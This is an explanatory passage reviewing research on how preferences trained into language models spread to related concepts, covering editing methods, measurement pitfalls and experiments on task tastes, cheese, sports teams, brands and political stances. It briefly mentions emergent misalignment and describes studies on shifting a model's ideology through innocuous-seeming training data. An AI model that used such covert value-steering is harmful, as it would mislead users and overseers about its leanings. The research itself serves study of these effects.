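# How a learned preference about one concept spreads to related concepts in language models

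## What does it mean for a learned preference to spread?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train these models in stages, and the later stages shape what a model tends to recommend, choose or approve of. The effects often reach beyond the training examples. A developer who trains a model to favour cycling may find that it also rates rail travel, carbon taxes or nearly everything more highly. Spillover is any change that the training causes in the model's attitude to something other than the target, which in this example is cycling.

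Developers use the same methods to give models values such as honesty, and they want those values to hold in situations that no training example covered. They also want to correct one bad tendency without changing the model's other behavior. Both goals depend on how far a change spreads and whether developers can predict where.

### Training and editing

During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the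 calendar for 2009.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text. The developer supplies questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers token by token. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used only 50 example answers per trait to shift traits such as cooperation and appetite for risk.

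In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a prompt, each whole answer gets a score, and an algorithm such as GRPO adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on comparisons between answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a specific response to copy, while RL also penalizes the answers to avoid. Lambert writes that RL from human feedback generalizes across domains far better than SFT. If so, both unwanted attitudes and good habits should spread further under RL.

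Model editing makes a small, direct change to the weights in order to alter one fact or behaviour. A well-known method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table: a vector k₁ that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector that encodes the fact comes out. To install a new fact v₁, the editor replaces W with a slightly different matrix Ŵ. In the form that *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) gives, the update is

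Ŵ = W + (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁)

Ŵk₁ equals v₁, as intended. For any other vector k, Ŵk differs from Wk by (v₁ − W k₁) times k₁ᵀk / k₁ᵀk₁, a fraction that is zero only when k is orthogonal to k₁. So even an edit this narrow changes the matrix's output for other subjects, in proportion to how much the model's internal representation of each overlaps with that of the edited subject. MEMIT, a successor, spreads its updates over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, but unrelated behaviour changes measurably as edits accumulate.

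### What counts as a preference

A preference, in a language model, is a stable tendency to choose, rate or favour one thing over another. Researchers infer it from the model's outputs, and the term does not imply that the model has feelings. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and found a range of such tendencies. For example, the models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting items alphabetically, than when it was creative.

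They used a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options, and then had the models carry out the task they had picked. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a simpler version. The model reads two descriptions of the state of the world and replies with only "A" or "B", and the researchers ask again with the options swapped because order alone can change the answer. Pooling the two orders gives a choice rate, such as picking cycling over driving 70% of the time. *Social Priors* (2026) skips the repeated sampling and takes the rate from the probabilities that the model assigns to A and B as the first token of its reply. Researchers have a reason to use this artificial-looking format. Developers train models to avoid open value judgments, so an open question tends to produce a hedge, and *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a forced choice gets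 past the hedging.

Ratings are a second measure. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to score an activity from 0 to 100 for how much they enjoy it, and words the question several ways so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. A third measure uses another model, the judge, to score the model's free-form answers. Hunter and colleagues' judge first rates whether an answer contains any evidence about the trait, and the researchers discard answers that score below 50 out of 100. The judge then rates how strongly each remaining answer expresses the trait.

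These measures can disagree, sometimes badly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as caution and verbosity, and compared the answers with human ratings of the models' replies. The average correlation was close to zero (0.09), although human raters and judge models agreed with each other reasonably well (0.51). Forced choices may also fail to predict how well a model works toward an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a ranking to each model's choices among outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then told the models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Work for a highly ranked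 outcome beat work for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of blind comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a simple instruction to do well won 76.8% of the time.

A model's preference can be very consistent on one test but make no visible difference on another. Spillover on one kind of test therefore doesn't establish spillover on other kinds. For example, if training on cycling raises a model's rating of trains, that doesn't show whether the model will recommend the train to a traveller.

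### Targets, relatives and controls

An experiment on spillover needs at least three kinds of test items. The target concept is the entity, topic or value about which the developer wants to change the model's preference. A related concept does not appear in the training data but is close to the target in meaning or association. A control concept has no expected link to the target and is included to detect changes that any training would cause.

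*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a clear example of the first two. The researchers fine-tuned one model on stories in which a helper's body language implied a liking for spreadsheet work and a dislike of giving emotional support, and another model on stories with the reverse. They removed stories whose narration stated the preference outright. When offered those two tasks, the first model chose spreadsheets with a probability of 66% and the second with 16%. The researchers then offered a related pair that the stories had left out, logic tasks and comfort media. The first model chose logic tasks with a probability of 61% and the second with 32%. The gap between the models was therefore 50 points on the original pair and 29 on the related one. Comparing two models with opposite training also removes any effect that the stories had on both models alike.

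*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) measured the political lean of models after fine-tuning on economic material. Left-leaning material moved the lean score on everyday topics, such as food and daily life, by 0.07 to 0.20. It also moved the negative control by 0.05. Politically balanced material left the control at zero, so the 0.05 shift probably came from the slant of the data rather than from fine-tuning itself. If so, subtracting the control as background would make spillover look smaller than it is.

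A second check is to train models on neutral data. Hunter and colleagues trained extra copies of each of their models on data that had the same format as their other training data but didn't target any trait. Any change in those copies cannot result from training toward a trait.

"Related" can mean at least three things. "Cycling" and "cyclone" share letters. A bicycle and a motorcycle share a function and a shape. A bicycle and a helmet share neither, but they often appear together in life and in text. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built the *SimLex-999* dataset to separate similarity from association. They give car and bike as an example of similar things, and car and petrol as an example of things that are merely associated. Similarity and association usually go together, but among word pairs that people readily associate, more than a tenth scored below 0.25 on a similarity scale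 from 0 to 1. Some of those pairs, such as wiggle and giggle, had little in common except sound. The text-trained models of 2014 captured association better than similarity. This still matters for spillover research, because a researcher who ranks concepts by "semantic distance" may have ranked them by how often they appear together. If a preference for bicycles spreads to helmets but not to motorcycles, it has skipped the nearer concept if distance means similarity, but not if distance means association.

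### Four things that can happen

Suppose a developer trains a model to favour cycling. The preference may not spread, in which case the model picks the bicycle in questions like those it was trained on but its other choices stay the same. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models can generalize surprisingly narrowly from fine-tuning. It tested knowledge, though, and attitudes may behave differently.

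The change may instead fade as concepts become less related in meaning to the trained one. Motorcycles and scooters would gain a good deal, trains a little, and home insulation nothing.

A third possibility is that the change follows an underlying value. If the training examples praised cycling for its low emissions, the model may have learned to favour low emissions. Its preference for insulation would then rise, while its preference for motorcycles would stay the same or fall. Motorcycles are a better test than trains because trains resemble bicycles a little and also pollute little, so a stronger preference for trains could come from either the resemblance or the low emissions.

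The last type is drift, the part of spillover that appears whatever the target was. After training, the model might rate jazz, tax reform and motorcycles all a little higher, as it would have if the target had been gardening. Hunter and colleagues estimate drift on a trait by averaging the trait's change over all the training runs that targeted something else. Real training runs can mix all of these types, and much of the work in an experiment is separating them.

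None of these outcomes is good or bad in itself; that depends on whether the spread is wanted. A model that has learned honesty only for the exact questions in its training set has learned little of use, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning for truthfulness improves accuracy outside the training domain. The same paper also describes emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as unsafe advice, leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

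Researchers who edit models test both whether a change spreads to related cases and whether it leaves unrelated ones alone. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they have traditionally checked whether the edit works on the original prompt (reliability), whether it holds when the question is reworded (generalization), and whether unrelated prompts keep their old answers (locality). Later benchmarks added ripple effects, the other facts that should change when one fact does. Preferences are harder to score this way. A model that learns a company has moved to Paris should also place the company in France, but no similar rule determines whether a model that favours cycling should also favour walking. The developer has to decide that before testing, because otherwise any result will look intended.

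### The generalization gradient

The simplest hypothesis about how spread fades comes from psychology. A generalization gradient describes how the probability of a learned response falls as a new stimulus gets further from the one in training. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that the fall is exponential, g(d) = e^(−kd), where d is psychological distance and k sets the steepness, so that each further step removes the same fraction of what remains. To measure this distance, researchers collect judgments of how similar many pairs of items are, then arrange the items in a space where similar ones lie close together. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain where the curve comes from. An animal that finds one plant poisonous can infer that some region of similar plants is poisonous too, but it does not know how large the region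 is. A very similar plant falls inside more of the possible regions than a less similar one, and averaging over the possible sizes gives a roughly exponential curve. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, found support for the law in 605,019 human judgments about pictures of animals, fruits and vegetables; one question asked how likely a second animal was to have an enzyme that the first one had. However, Nosofsky (1988) reported identification and categorization data that followed a Gaussian curve, which stays nearly flat close to the training item and then drops. A language model may not follow either curve, but the exponential gives a prediction specific enough to test.

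### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher trains a model to favour a target concept and measures, before and after training, how often it chooses each of four concepts over a fixed set of alternatives.

| Concept | Before | After | Change (points) | Minus control (points) | Share of target effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 90% | 40 | 35 | 1.00 |
| Close relative | 50% | 70% | 20 | 15 | 0.43 |
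| Distant relative | 50% | 55% | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Control | 50% | 55% | 5 | – | – |

The control rose by 5 points even though it has no link to the target, so the researcher treats 5 points as drift and subtracts them from every other row. The last column is the spillover ratio, which is the related concept's change divided by the target's change, after subtracting the control's change from both. For the close relative that is 15/35, or 0.43. Without the subtraction, the ratios would be 0.50 and 0.13, and the preference would seem to have spread to both relatives.

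The numbers also provide a test of the gradient. If the distant relative lies twice as far from the target as the close one, an exponential curve predicts a ratio of 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.18, which puts it a little over 6 points above the control. Finding no effect there would count against the curve if the test could detect a 6-point difference. With 100 independent choices and a rate near 50%, the standard error of a single rate is already 5 points. If the distant relative lies four times as far away, the predicted effect shrinks to about 1 point, which few tests could distinguish from zero.

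### How the measurement goes wrong

The most mundane problem is that test questions overlap. A question meant to measure the model's attitude to scooters may let it praise bicycles, so the researcher counts the target preference twice. Hunter and colleagues scored every reference answer for each of their 24 traits on all the other traits' scales, removed the questions that moved more than one unintended trait too far, and wrote replacements. They concede that their training answers still never expressed one trait cleanly, since any natural reply hints at many others. Some of what looks like spread inside the model may therefore have already been in the training data.

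Judge models have their own biases. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists a preference for answers the judge itself wrote, for longer answers and for answers that come first. Contreras saw the length effect directly, with judges' ratings of verbosity correlating with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers longer, a judge that favors length may score a change in style as a change in attitude. A second judge helps somewhat. When Hunter and colleagues had another model rescore 1,200 answers, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92. But two judges can share a bias that their agreement won't reveal, and the study only spot-checked scores against human raters.

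A concept that the model already chooses 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, however strong the spillover. The usual remedy is to convert rates to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On that scale, a rise from 90 to 95% is nearly four times as large as a rise from 50 to 55%. The choice of scale also changes the spillover ratio. For the close relative in the worked example, the ratio is 0.43 in percentage points but 0.32 in log-odds for the same data, so ratios from two studies are comparable only if both used the same scale.

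Some training only makes a model's ratings more extreme. For example, a model that rated most concepts near the midpoint of 50 might afterwards give 80 to those it had slightly favoured and 20 to those it had slightly disfavoured. If the related concepts in a test all started above the midpoint, their higher ratings would look like spillover. Researchers can detect this by choosing related and control concepts from both sides of the midpoint, because the ratings that started below it will fall.

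Training can also make a model less coherent, which pushes choice rates towards 50%. If the answers become random, a related concept that the model used to choose 20% of the time will rise to 50%, an apparent gain of 30 points. Subtracting the change in a control that began at 50% doesn't correct this, because random answers leave the control at 50%. A better check is to fit a ranking to some of the choices and see how well it predicts the rest, before and after training. In the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested without fine-tuning, the rankings predicted 94% of the remaining choices. If the figure for a fine-tuned model is far below what it was before training, the model's apparent new preferences are probably noise.

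## Does liking one thing make a model like similar things?

A model trained to like one thing often comes to like very similar things too. How much further the preference spreads, and in which direction, seems to depend on details a developer could easily overlook, such as who expresses the preference in the training text and what text the model was trained on beforehand. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in 2026 on harmless tastes in office work, school subjects, cheese and sports teams.

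### Spreadsheets and Latin

For the spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting*, a language model wrote dialogues in which one character asks for help with a spreadsheet or a personal crisis and another gives competent advice. Neither character states a preference. A second model then added narration. In one story, the helper reaches for the keyboard while still looking at her colleague. In another, the helper stops typing when someone mentions a named range. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, on three sets of 4,000 stories. One set implied a preference for spreadsheets over emotional support, another implied the reverse, and the third had neutral narration.

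Before this training, the model had a 36% probability of choosing spreadsheets over emotional support. The neutral stories raised it to 43%, the "likes" stories raised it to 66%, and the "dislikes" stories lowered it to 16%. The researchers repeated the experiment with Latin and botany, and the increase from the "likes" stories was larger. Stories about a helper who liked Latin raised the probability of choosing Latin from 36% to 81%, and stories about one who disliked it lowered the probability to 22%.

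They also offered the models pairs of tasks that were not in the stories. The table gives the probability of choosing the first task in each pair.

| Choice offered | In the stories? | "Likes" model | "Dislikes" model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin or botany | Yes | 81% | 22% | 59 |
| Ancient Greek or zoology | No | 84% | 28% | 56 |
| Cryptography or mycology | No | 70% | 50% | 20 |
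| Linguistics or geology | No | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Spreadsheets or emotional support | Yes | 66% | 16% | 50 |
| Logic or comfort media | No | 61% | 32% | 29 |
| Tabletop strategy or heartfelt writing | No | 41% | 24% | 17 |
| Investing or celebrations and gifts | No | 50% | 37% | 13 |

The Latin rows look like a generalization gradient. The gap for Ancient Greek is nearly as large as the gap for Latin, while the gaps for cryptography and linguistics are about a third and a quarter the size of Latin's. The spreadsheet rows fit less well. Investing seems at least as close to spreadsheets as a hard Sudoku does, yet it has the smallest gap. But the researchers did not measure how similar the tasks were, and each choice was between two tasks, so the gap may depend on both. For example, choosing a birthday gift may be less similar to comforting someone than choosing a romance novel is.

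The Greek result is probably less impressive than it looks. One Latin test item asks the model to help someone translate a short passage into English, and one Greek item is the same request with the language changed. A botany item asks for a simple explanation of photosynthesis, and a zoology item asks for one of animal respiration. To some extent, the researchers were asking the trained question again. The 15 to 20 points for linguistics and cryptography are better evidence that the preference spread to new subjects.

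The data also don't show what the model learned. It may have learned to like Latin, and to like other subjects less the less they are related to it, or it may have learned to prefer language and symbols to natural science. Either would produce the ordering in the table. A task such as translating a botanist's Latin description of a plant would help distinguish the two, because it is close to Latin but belongs to the disfavoured science. The researchers also didn't include a pair unrelated to both subjects, such as cooking and carpentry, which would have shown whether the two models differed there too.

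Preferences spread much more in one direction than the other in the one untrained pair for which the main results include a neutral baseline. Models trained on neutral stories chose logic over comfort media with a probability of 36%. The "likes spreadsheets" stories raised this by 25 points, about as much as they raised the choice of spreadsheets itself. The "dislikes spreadsheets" stories lowered it by only 4 points, though they lowered the choice of spreadsheets by 27. So a preference for spreadsheets carried over to logic puzzles, but a preference for emotional support barely carried over to romance novels. Comparing only the two oppositely trained models would not show this difference.

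Some of the stories showed the helper's preferences less subtly than "body language" suggests. Two judge models removed any story whose narration named the helper's attitude to the task, such as "a flash of distaste", but their instructions allowed named feelings, so a story could stay in the data if it said that dread settled in the helper's chest. Getting from a character's dread to the model's own answer on a multiple-choice question is still a real generalization.

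With GPT-4.1 the results were weaker and messier. The model trained on "likes Latin" stories chose Latin with 43% probability, compared with 30% for the model trained on neutral stories and 15% for the one trained on "dislikes" stories. The three models ranked in the same order on every untrained pair. In the spreadsheet experiment, training on neutral stories alone made GPT-4.1 much less likely to choose spreadsheets, and the researchers did not investigate why.

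### Which characters the model learns from

The same paper shows that a model picked up a habit more often from a helpful character than from a dismissive one. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with a polite and helpful adviser and half with a dismissive one. In 2,000 stories of each kind, someone tells the adviser not to do something, and the helpful adviser then starts talking about bees, or the dismissive one about crows. The researchers chose pointless habits so that if the model brought up bees in an ordinary chat, it must have learned to do so from the stories. In test conversations, the model showed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn, and averaged the results.

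The assistant takes on more from characters that resemble it, which the researchers call the affinity effect. The gap narrowed when the rival character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it (about 30% against 20%). The gap reversed when the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, which shows that the model had learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which one appeared.

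The resemblance that matters can be hard to guess. In another set of stories, the helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of helpers from schools such as Stanford and MIT 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from schools such as the University of Northern Iowa.

Opinions transferred too. Some stories had a character argue for protecting future generations, and others had a character argue for helping people alive today. When the advocates of future generations came from elite universities, the trained model gave future-focused answers to 54.8% of open questions, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random. The result was less clear when the model had to choose between charities. Reversing which side had the elite universities changed how often it chose the future-focused charity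 by 27 percentage points, but training on the debates with randomly assigned universities raised that rate by 53 points, from 16.3% to 69.2%. Without the random version, a reader might have attributed most of that increase to the elite universities.

The affinity effect adds a second kind of similarity to the spread of preferences. The Latin results concern similarity between subjects, while the bee and crow results concern similarity between the model and whoever holds the preference. A rude character's love of spreadsheets would probably influence the model less than a kind character's, though the researchers tested rudeness only with quirks like the bee one. They also acknowledge that their characters may differ in unintended ways, such as tone or role in the plot. The university stories largely avoid that problem because only the name changes.

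### Cheese

The spreadsheet stories don't explain the helper's taste. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models an explanation before training the taste. They did this through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning in which a model trains on synthetic documents about a subject. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by a liking for affordable, accessible things and the other by a liking for American culture. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

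The models generalized differently. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models were trained on the same cheese chats, so the chats can't explain the difference.

Cream cheese is cheap and American, but it is also mild, soft and white. A model that learns to prefer it could have learned any of those preferences, or just a fact about which cheese to name. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For two candidate values V₁ and V₂ and a set of examples D,

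P(V₁ | D) / P(V₂ | D) = [P(D | V₁) / P(D | V₂)] × [P(V₁) / P(V₂)]

If both values predict every cheese choice equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, however many examples D contains. The odds after training then equal the odds before it, so only those earlier odds determine which value the model adopts. A neural network does not literally carry out this calculation, but the formula gives a reason to expect that earlier training documents will influence how the model generalizes an ambiguous preference.

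It also predicts that a few unambiguous examples should have a large effect. Suppose the assistant in a chat prefers an expensive American cheddar to a cheap Danish blue, and that this choice has a probability of 0.9 if it values Americanness and 0.1 if it values affordability. One such chat multiplies the odds in favour of Americanness by 9, and three multiply them by 729.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 assignments for which the charter and the profit rule gave the same answer. On new cases where the rules disagreed, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit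 model chose profit 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite rule, the charter model's rate fell to 13% and the profit model's to 46%, even though the models had trained on 190 million tokens of documents. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

### What the cheese itself contributes

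Training a model on many documents that praise American culture may make it more pro-American even without the cheese chats. To check this, Li and colleagues trained some models on the documents and on general instructions but left out the cheese chats. Those models generalized less well to the intended value than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats, so the chats seem to have helped.

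Baines and colleagues reran the experiment on six models, with every combination of documents and cheese chats, and looked for an interaction. For a trait T, such as how pro-American the answers are, they calculated

T(documents + cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose the score is 0.50 with neither, 0.55 with cheese only, 0.70 with documents only and 0.75 with both. The interaction is 0.75 − 0.55 − 0.70 + 0.50 = 0. The documents added 0.20, the cheese added 0.05, and neither changed the other's effect. A positive interaction would mean the documents changed how the cheese preference spread, which is what the underdetermination argument predicts.

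| Model | Interaction for affordability (95% interval) | Interaction for Americanness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
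| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, one of them barely. Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, shows the interaction only for Americanness, Nemo shows it only for affordability, and Qwen shows it for neither. Baines and colleagues see strong evidence that the documents alone can shift a model's attitudes, though the size of the shift varies a lot between models. They see only weak evidence that the documents redirect a later preference.

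In the rerun, Llama and OLMo models trained on the cheese chats without any special documents scored at least as high on affordability as those trained on the affordability documents first. For Americanness, cheese training seems to have lowered the scores of some models. OLMo, Qwen and Nemo were more pro-American after the American documents alone than after the documents plus cheese. Because their interactions are positive, cheese training without the documents must have lowered their pro-American scores by even more, in OLMo's case by more than 0.09. Training these models to like cream cheese therefore did not make them more pro-American. However, any extra fine-tuning could have caused the drop, and a comparison with chats about an unrelated preference would have helped to show whether cheese was responsible.

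Neither study settles the question. The replication used only one training run per condition, and its researchers had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring. Li and colleagues used four runs per condition but reported cheese results for only one model. The logic of underdetermined examples seems sound to the extent that models learn values from such data at all, but it is much less certain that a particular set of documents will steer a particular model.

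### Sports teams

Sports teams have political associations in the United States, at least by region. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tests whether training a model to favour a region's teams also shifts its political views toward those associated with the region. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples that asked for its favourite sports team and answered with a team from the American South, such as Clemson football. A second copy was trained on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. The models answered nine political questions, chosen in advance, with a digit from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of the most likely digits.

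Both models' answers changed a lot, but the prediction failed. They gave similar answers to most questions, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Their answers became more supportive of the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Both often rated support for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original model had answered 5. Occasionally they rated support for gay marriage at 1, where the original had almost always answered 9. Because two different sets of teams produced similar results, most of the change looks like drift.

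Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to voice opinions. The original model tended to explain its ratings with a disclaimer that an AI has no personal views, whereas every training example named a favourite. This explanation fits the ICE answers well, because a model might give a 5 to avoid the question. But it doesn't explain why the gay marriage answers moved from 9 to 1, since a 9 is already an opinion.

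The other explanation Terry considers is that the models became less coherent. Before training, the model put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. After training, the probabilities were more spread out, as they would be if the model were partly guessing. Terry also inserted selected ratings into the conversation and asked for an explanation of each one 50 times. Given a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it had meant 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model explained a rating of 9 for abortion with a remark about anxiety and taco ingredients. The fine-tuned models had similar trouble with ordinary ratings that matched the original model's, which the original could almost always justify. This suggests that the trouble didn't come only from having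 to defend numbers they would rarely choose.

The training data may have directly caused the wider spread of answers. It repeated one question about a hundred times with a different answer each time, and the best way to fit such data is to spread probability over many answers. A model that learned to do this on questions about teams might also do it on questions about abortion. A third model, trained on a hundred different favourite colours, would be a useful control. If its political answers scattered in the same way, the effect would not depend on sports.

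The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against spread by association. Politics is only distantly related to football, and Terry did not test more closely related preferences, such as whether the Southern model also preferred Southern cities or food. Some Southern states, such as Florida, are also coastal, which may have blurred the contrast. Each set of teams also had only one training run. Terry later worked with Hunter and colleagues, whose larger study found that training moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its pretrained base version regardless of the target trait. A base model has not learned to disclaim opinions or to answer consistently, so a similar drift might explain the sports result, but nobody has shown this.

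### Brands, sauces and bosses

A prompt about one concept can change how a model responds to related concepts, without any training. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, added "you adore cheese" to a prompt, and two models became more likely to choose tasks that involved cheese. A score computed from the models' internal activity predicted these shifts with a correlation of about 0.95. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect for identity. When a prompt stated which model it was addressing, that model's associations became more favourable to entities connected with it, such as its company's chief executive. The same happened with an entity invented for the test, about which the model had no prior information. Fine-tuning may therefore not need to create links between concepts, because a single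 sentence in a prompt can activate existing ones.

Commercial training also changes tastes that nobody targeted. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand and then to recommend one. In 26 of 42 categories, the brand they recommended most often differed from the one they named most often. For running shoes, they most often named Nike but recommended Brooks. To find the source of this difference, Parikh examined three series of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training.

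Supervised fine-tuning changed the choice between the two brands little from what it was after pretraining. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, raised the recommended brand's share by 24, 11 and 16 points in the three series. Yet the training pairs contained almost no advice about brands. In 260,000 pairs for one series, the better answer named the recommended brand three times. Choices unrelated to brands also changed. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% after pretraining to 6% after DPO.

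Parikh suspects that DPO changed the models' brand choices because they picked up the preferences of the other models that judged the training answers. In the Tulu 3 series, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated all the answers, and DPO moved the choice towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. This is suggestive, though Parikh had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. DPO might instead make models avoid the obvious answer. It did tend to shift recommendations towards brands that were less obvious to a pretrained model, but the correlations were small (between −0.14 and −0.23), and the obvious brand's share did not fall in the 16 categories where models recommend it anyway.

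If Parikh is right, a model can pick up a preference for pesto from a judge's general sense of a good answer, even if the data never states that preference explicitly. The evidence is less controlled than in the spreadsheet experiment, because nobody trained a second copy using a judge that had different preferences. All three series also come from one lab and were trained with similar methods. When Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of reading probabilities, the change in brands appeared during reinforcement learning, the stage after DPO.

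## Does a stance on one political topic change stances on others?

In the United States, someone who wants lower taxes is also more likely to oppose gun control, although neither view implies the other. Language models learn from text that such people write, so politics is a natural place to look for spillover, and it is the most studied case. Training a model on one political topic usually shifts its answers on others, sometimes by as much as on the topic itself. It's less clear how much of this shift is ideological, because training on politically balanced data also changes a model's answers.

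### From immigration to guns

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that later work builds on. They built IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. They started with survey questions from the Pew Research Center, then used GPT-4 to write similar questions, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each.

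They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-7B on up to about 1,000 answers from one political side on a single topic, after removing questions that also touched on another topic. GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and a model's score is the average of these labels. The table shows how fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about immigration affected scores on the other five topics. The scores are calculated from the share of each label reported in the paper.

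| Test topic | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | +0.64 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Economy | −0.78 | +0.62 | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Gender | −0.85 | +0.40 | −0.78 | −0.08 |
| Race | −0.82 | +0.53 | −0.83 | −0.19 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.16 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

GPT-3.5 moved from left to right on every topic. Llama ended slightly left of neutral on every topic, having moved right on race but left on guns. Still, a copy of Llama trained on left-leaning immigration answers scored −0.57 on guns, which was further left than the copy trained on right-leaning ones, as expected. Other training topics had stronger effects. For example, training on right-leaning answers about race moved Llama's economy score from −0.66 to +0.68.

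For GPT-3.5, the topic of the training data sometimes made almost no difference. Its race score rose from −0.82 to +0.69 after training on right-leaning answers about race, and to +0.70 after training on right-leaning answers about the economy. The spillover ratio is therefore about 1, although the experiment included no unrelated control questions to estimate drift.

The design may have enlarged these shifts. Chen and colleagues prompted the models for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", though they listed neutral as an option. Under that instruction a model will tend to take a side, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to determine which. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the models might only have learned phrases that GPT-4 labels as partisan. Chen and colleagues checked this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 propositions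 that places people on an economic and a social axis, and with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89 on those questions, depending on the topic, but moved Llama by only 0.03 to 0.34. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, later found the cross-topic effect in four newer Llama and Qwen models.

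### Two hundred answers about economics

The IdeoINST answers are openly political, and a company would probably notice them in its training data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tests material that looks more harmless. Claude Opus 4 answered each of 200 technical economics questions three times, once with a free-market slant, once with a slant towards regulation and redistribution, and once with balance. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption and the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth. The researchers instructed Claude to write dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

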